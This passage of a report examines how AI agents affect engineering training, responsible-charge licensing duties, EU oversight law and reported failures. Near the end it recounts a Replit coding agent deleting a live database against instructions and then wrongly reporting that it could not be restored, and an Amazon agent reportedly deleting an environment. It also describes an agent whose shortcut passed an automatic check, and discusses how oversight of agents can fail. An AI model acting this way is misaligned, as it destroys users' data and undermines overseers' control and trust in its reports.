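Mentors probably post to a mailing list more often when something has gone wrong, so the discussions may exaggerate the problems. The study also reports no measurements of mentors' time before and after AI. Volunteers can stop mentoring more easily than a senior engineer whose job includes supervising graduates. But a firm pays for that engineer's time, and in the invented example, another $10,000 a year of checking would raise the cost of training a junior from $150,000 to $180,000.

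### Engineers outside software

None of these skill studies tested civil, structural or mechanical engineers. The payroll records include such engineers, but the 13% figure combines many occupations, so it doesn't show what happened to graduates in these fields.

Firms in these fields probably had less reason to cut graduate jobs by late 2026, because agents that design structures were still mostly prototypes. Licensing may also slow any change. An American graduate typically needs about four years of experience to qualify for an engineering license, and firms need licensed engineers to seal their designs. Firms therefore have a reason to keep training graduates, though each can still hope to hire engineers trained elsewhere. If graduate hiring did fall in 2027, the shortage of newly licensed engineers would not appear until about 2031.

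A structural engineering firm could notice the problem much earlier by recording who does the first version of each calculation. If its graduates used to size 200 beams a year and now size 20, they are missing most of the practice their seniors had, even if the firm employs as many graduates as ever.

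## Professional rules and reported failures

When a firm's graduates seldom size beams themselves, it still needs a licensed engineer to seal its drawings. That engineer is responsible for the design, even if AI agents did all the calculations. Professional bodies have begun to explain what this duty requires when AI has done part of the work, and the European Union has passed a law on how people must be able to oversee certain AI systems.

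### Responsible charge

American engineers may seal only work done under their *responsible charge*, the legal duty to direct and control it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines this as requiring active involvement from conception to completion. Engineers must make the engineering decisions themselves or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough.

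State licensing boards enforce their own versions of this rule. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) quote a state regulation requiring engineers to have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, as well as at the end. Engineers must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

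In Luo and colleagues' beam-design system, the engineer has to confirm details such as the span before she gets the final report. She has a good claim to have directed the work if she thinks about each detail, but if she clicks through them and reads only the report, she has reviewed a finished design, which does not count as responsible charge under NSPE's definition. The log could look the same in both cases, so it would be weak evidence that she was in responsible charge.

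The duty doesn't apply to all engineers. Most software developers never seal documents, and many American mechanical engineers work for manufacturers under exemptions from licensing. What they must check depends mainly on their employers, contracts and product-safety law.

### One engineer, two documents

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the duty to AI in its Case 24-2. An environmental engineer, "Engineer A", had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A had strong technical expertise but was less confident about writing, and had relied on a mentor to review drafts. The mentor had retired, so Engineer A used AI for both the report and the design.

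Engineer A checked the AI's draft of the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. An AI drafting tool that was new to the market and to Engineer A produced the design documents. Engineer A gave these only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but found it otherwise satisfactory. The client also found that the design documents had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

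The board found the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had verified the text, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and left out necessary technical citations. For the design documents, the board held that using the tool was acceptable in itself, but Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge.

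The two conclusions differ mainly because Engineer A checked one document properly and not the other. The board compares the proper use of AI to supervising an intern, where the engineer sets the constraints, challenges the recommendations and accepts the result only after understanding it. It also treats the errors in the plans as a sign of insufficient diligence. That is reasonable here, but a careful engineer can also miss an error, and Engineer A would have been no more in charge of the plans if the tool had happened to get them right.

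Engineer A checked the writing, a known weakness, more carefully than the design, which was closer to the engineer's strengths. One case can't show how common this is, but it illustrates that someone can be competent to find an error without looking for it. Similarly, the experts in Ma and colleagues' study missed errors in analyses they were qualified to judge.

The opinion is less clear about whether engineers must tell the client they used AI. Its discussion states that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit for engineering work. It concludes, however, that Engineer A had no obligation to disclose unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. An engineer can satisfy both passages by telling the client.

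The board's approach is older than generative AI. In 1990 it accepted that engineers could seal documents made with computer-aided design software if the engineers, or people under their direction, had prepared them. A later case, 98-3, concerned a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that someone who had never designed a highway could do so by pointing and clicking. The board held that an engineer with no experience of such work could not ethically offer to do it by relying on the CD-ROM.

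### What the guidance requires

Three other bodies have published advice on AI. The North Carolina board approved its guidelines in July 2025. The Institution of Structural Engineers published *Implementing AI in structural engineering* for firms. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations, published its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* in July 2026.

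| | North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Institution of Structural Engineers | Engineers Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The engineer must be able to reproduce the output without AI | A senior engineer could review AI-produced designs | Checks increase with risk, up to formal verification and independent review |
| Records | Inputs, outputs, processing methods, tool assessments and validation | AI policy, risk assessments, and details of tools and data | Use of AI in technical decisions, with links to source data and standards |
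| Competence | Engineers should use AI only in fields they have already mastered | Training, and no AI tools for the most junior engineers until they show they understand the process | Engineers should know how the tools typically fail, and approve only work they understand |

North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce the output without AI is the strictest, and it comes close to a rule against skill loss. An engineer who can no longer design a continuous beam without AI can't meet it. Engineers could presumably still use an ordinary solver, because the guidelines require independence only from AI programs. But the guidelines include no test of this ability, so an engineer whose skill has faded could seal the design in good faith.

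The rule is also harder to apply when agents have searched for a design. Suppose a team of agents compares 10,000 layouts for a building frame and recommends one. The engineer can analyse that layout herself but can't repeat the search. She can then vouch that the frame is strong enough, which matters most for public safety, but not that it is the cheapest of the 10,000.

Engineers Europe's approach saves effort by matching the checks to the task. Tidying up text needs only a basic review, a preliminary analysis needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data, and anything that influences a design decision needs the full set of checks. However, a task can change category without anyone noticing. An agent's summary of a soil report may look like routine paperwork, but if the summary omits a high water table and the designer relies on it, the foundation design won't account for the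 groundwater.

Only the Institution of Structural Engineers deals directly with the risk that engineers never learn skills in the first place. It warns that firms may be "deskilling" younger engineers by giving AI the tasks that graduates used to do, and it proposes withholding the tools until these engineers have demonstrated competence. The experiments on learning give this some support, since people who let an AI do the work often learned less. But some AI tutors did no harm to learning or even improved it, so a firm could also let graduates use AI that criticises their calculations while blocking AI that does the calculations for them.

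None of the three documents mentions agents that plan and act over many steps, and none includes evidence of how many errors its checks would catch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does address agents. It says people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse an action is. For a beam, those points could be the span, the supports, the choice of design and the final calculations. Under the same principle, people can relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. An engineer in responsible charge would still need to stay involved enough to explain the decisions made between those points.

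### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

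These rules are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components of critical infrastructure. For AI built into products covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of these, on quality management, had appeared.

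Most of the agents that engineers use are probably outside Article 14. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on draft guidelines, gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges and one that adjusts traffic lights. A tool that predicts when infrastructure needs maintenance is not covered if other safeguards work without it. All the high-risk examples operate in infrastructure that is already running, whereas a design agent finishes its work before construction begins.

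The boundary could still change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance from the definition of a safety component, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. An undersized beam endangers people, but a design agent would also have to be part of a regulated product or of the running of infrastructure, and it usually is neither.

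In some of the Commission's examples, a system can lead its user into automation bias without being high-risk. One such system warns a power-grid operator of likely outages. It is not high-risk, partly because it only informs a person who then decides what to do, so Article 14 wouldn't require its provider to do anything about automation bias.

Even where Article 14 applies, making overseers aware of automation bias may do little to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable awareness falls on providers, while the bias arises at the organisation using the system, which controls the overseer's workload, training and working conditions, all of which affect the bias. The Act separately requires the organisation to assign oversight to competent people. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just add a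 notice about automation bias, and argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that reduce it. They also warn that overseers may overcorrect by rejecting good output to be safe.

Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer was biased, a regulator would have to know the right decision, and one wrong approval doesn't establish a pattern. Structural calculations at least have answers that others can check, so planting errors in them could provide the evidence. Article 14 doesn't require such tests or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

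### Whether people can do what the rules require

Critics of mandated oversight argue that it makes people answer for failures they have little chance of preventing. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) write that to oversee an agent effectively, a person must know what it can do, see enough of what it is doing, be able to control its behaviour, and have the chance to intervene in time. They find that makers of agents concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. But people can't intervene effectively without knowing when they need to.

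They give an example of how much there can be to observe. Researchers asked a team of five agents a trivia question about which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read it.

Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own data. One agent had to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies, but used one fly's speed for the whole group. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An agent could make the same kind of mistake by analysing one beam and copying the result to 12 others with slightly different loads. Responsible charge covers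 the method as well as the result, so an engineer who only compared the final number with an expected value would miss an error she is responsible for.

People who are formally accountable but can't see how decisions are made can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", absorbing blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve fluent, easily skimmed work, developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, and training then produces agents whose work is even easier to approve without thought.

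Samir Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. The case that oversight is difficult is strong and fits the low detection rates in experiments. The claim that oversight damages the overseer's skills goes beyond the evidence, because the studies of doctors found a decline in Poland but no clear one in Norway, and neither study involved people supervising agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

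A good reply to the critics is that a named engineer who can lose her licence over a collapsed floor has a strong reason to demand better checks before she signs. Her firm has a reason to pay for them because it can't deliver the design without her seal. Even if she is poor at spotting errors herself, she can insist on a solver, a second engineer or a more limited role for the agents. All the groups the ACEC Research Institute interviewed agreed that engineers remain responsible when they use AI. The institute concludes that AI therefore raises the standard for how firms govern their work.

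Suppose, for illustration, that an independent check costs $2,000 per design, and one design in 500 contains an error that would cause $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 per design, so the check is worth buying if it catches more than a fifth of such errors. A firm that has to pay for the damage then has enough incentive to buy the check, but a firm that can leave the loss with its client or a salaried engineer saves $2,000 by skipping it. The engineer would want the check, but it won't happen unless she controls the budget or can refuse to sign the design.

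Responsibility therefore improves checking mainly when it comes with power. Responsible charge includes some of that power, because the engineer must be able to change or reject the work. A developer who approves an agent's command at a prompt often has much less, especially if her manager has set her a quota of tasks. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and give those people enough time and training. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves the work shouldn't benefit from its approval. No study described here compares firms with and without a named responsible person, so the size of the effect is unknown.

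The biology laboratory also found a check that suits people better than reading logs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher plotted both and could see at a glance whether the analysis still resembled walking. Structural engineers have similar cues. A beam supported at each end bends most in the middle under an even load, so a diagram that peaks elsewhere signals an error. Such cues can miss errors, as in the laboratory, where a mismatch between two programming languages could shift every label by one video frame and still leave the plot looking plausible.

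### What reported failures can tell us

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but that instruction was the only check, and nothing in the software enforced it. The agent then incorrectly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

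AI's role in outages at Amazon is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud services had gone down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had reportedly decided to delete and rebuild an environment. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer had broader access permissions than intended, and argued that any tool could have caused it. The company later required peer review for access to live systems.

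Both accounts may be right. The agent may have made a bad choice that proper permissions would have made harmless. Which one people call the cause depends largely on which they think someone should have prevented. A similar argument arose in March 2026 over outages of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice that a tool took from an outdated internal page. If so, the engineer relied too much on the tool, but a person still made the change.

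The closest thing structural engineering has to a collection of cases is CROSS, a confidential reporting scheme for structural safety. Lockhart (2026), in *Digital reflections*, summarises the Institution of Structural Engineers' review of more than 900 CROSS reports. Digital processes were involved in 43% of the reports: calculation errors in 22%, errors in building models in 13%, and incorrect use of monitoring methods in 8%. Lockhart attributes the calculation errors largely to inconsistent calculations and assumptions. The summary doesn't count AI separately or describe what checks were in place, so the 43% is not evidence about AI agents. The summary does show that engineers had trouble checking work done with more familiar digital tools, such as spreadsheets.

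Engineers now do almost all their calculations on computers, so most calculation errors will involve a computer even if computers have made such errors rarer. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show that digital work is riskier than working on paper, and it isn't the rate at which digital work fails. To compare the risks, the institution would need to know how many designs engineers produced each way and how many of each went wrong.

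Reports of agents' failures have the same limitation. Twenty deleted databases reported in a year would be a rate of one in 1,000 if agents changed live databases 20,000 times that year, but one in a million if they changed them 20 million times. The true number of deletions is also unknown, because a team that restores its data has little reason to tell anyone, while a dramatic failure at a famous company attracts attention. People also delete databases by mistake, so even an accurate rate for agents would need to be compared with the rate for people.

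A single case can still show how a failure happens and which safeguard would have stopped it. After reading about the Replit case, a team can check whether its agents have access to live data and whether it can restore a backup. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises firms to set up ways to report concerns about AI, anonymously if necessary, to shut down unsafe tools, and to trace other projects that may contain the same error. If those reports included which tool the engineer used and who checked the result, and firms also counted all their AI-assisted designs, the profession could start to estimate how often such designs go wrong.
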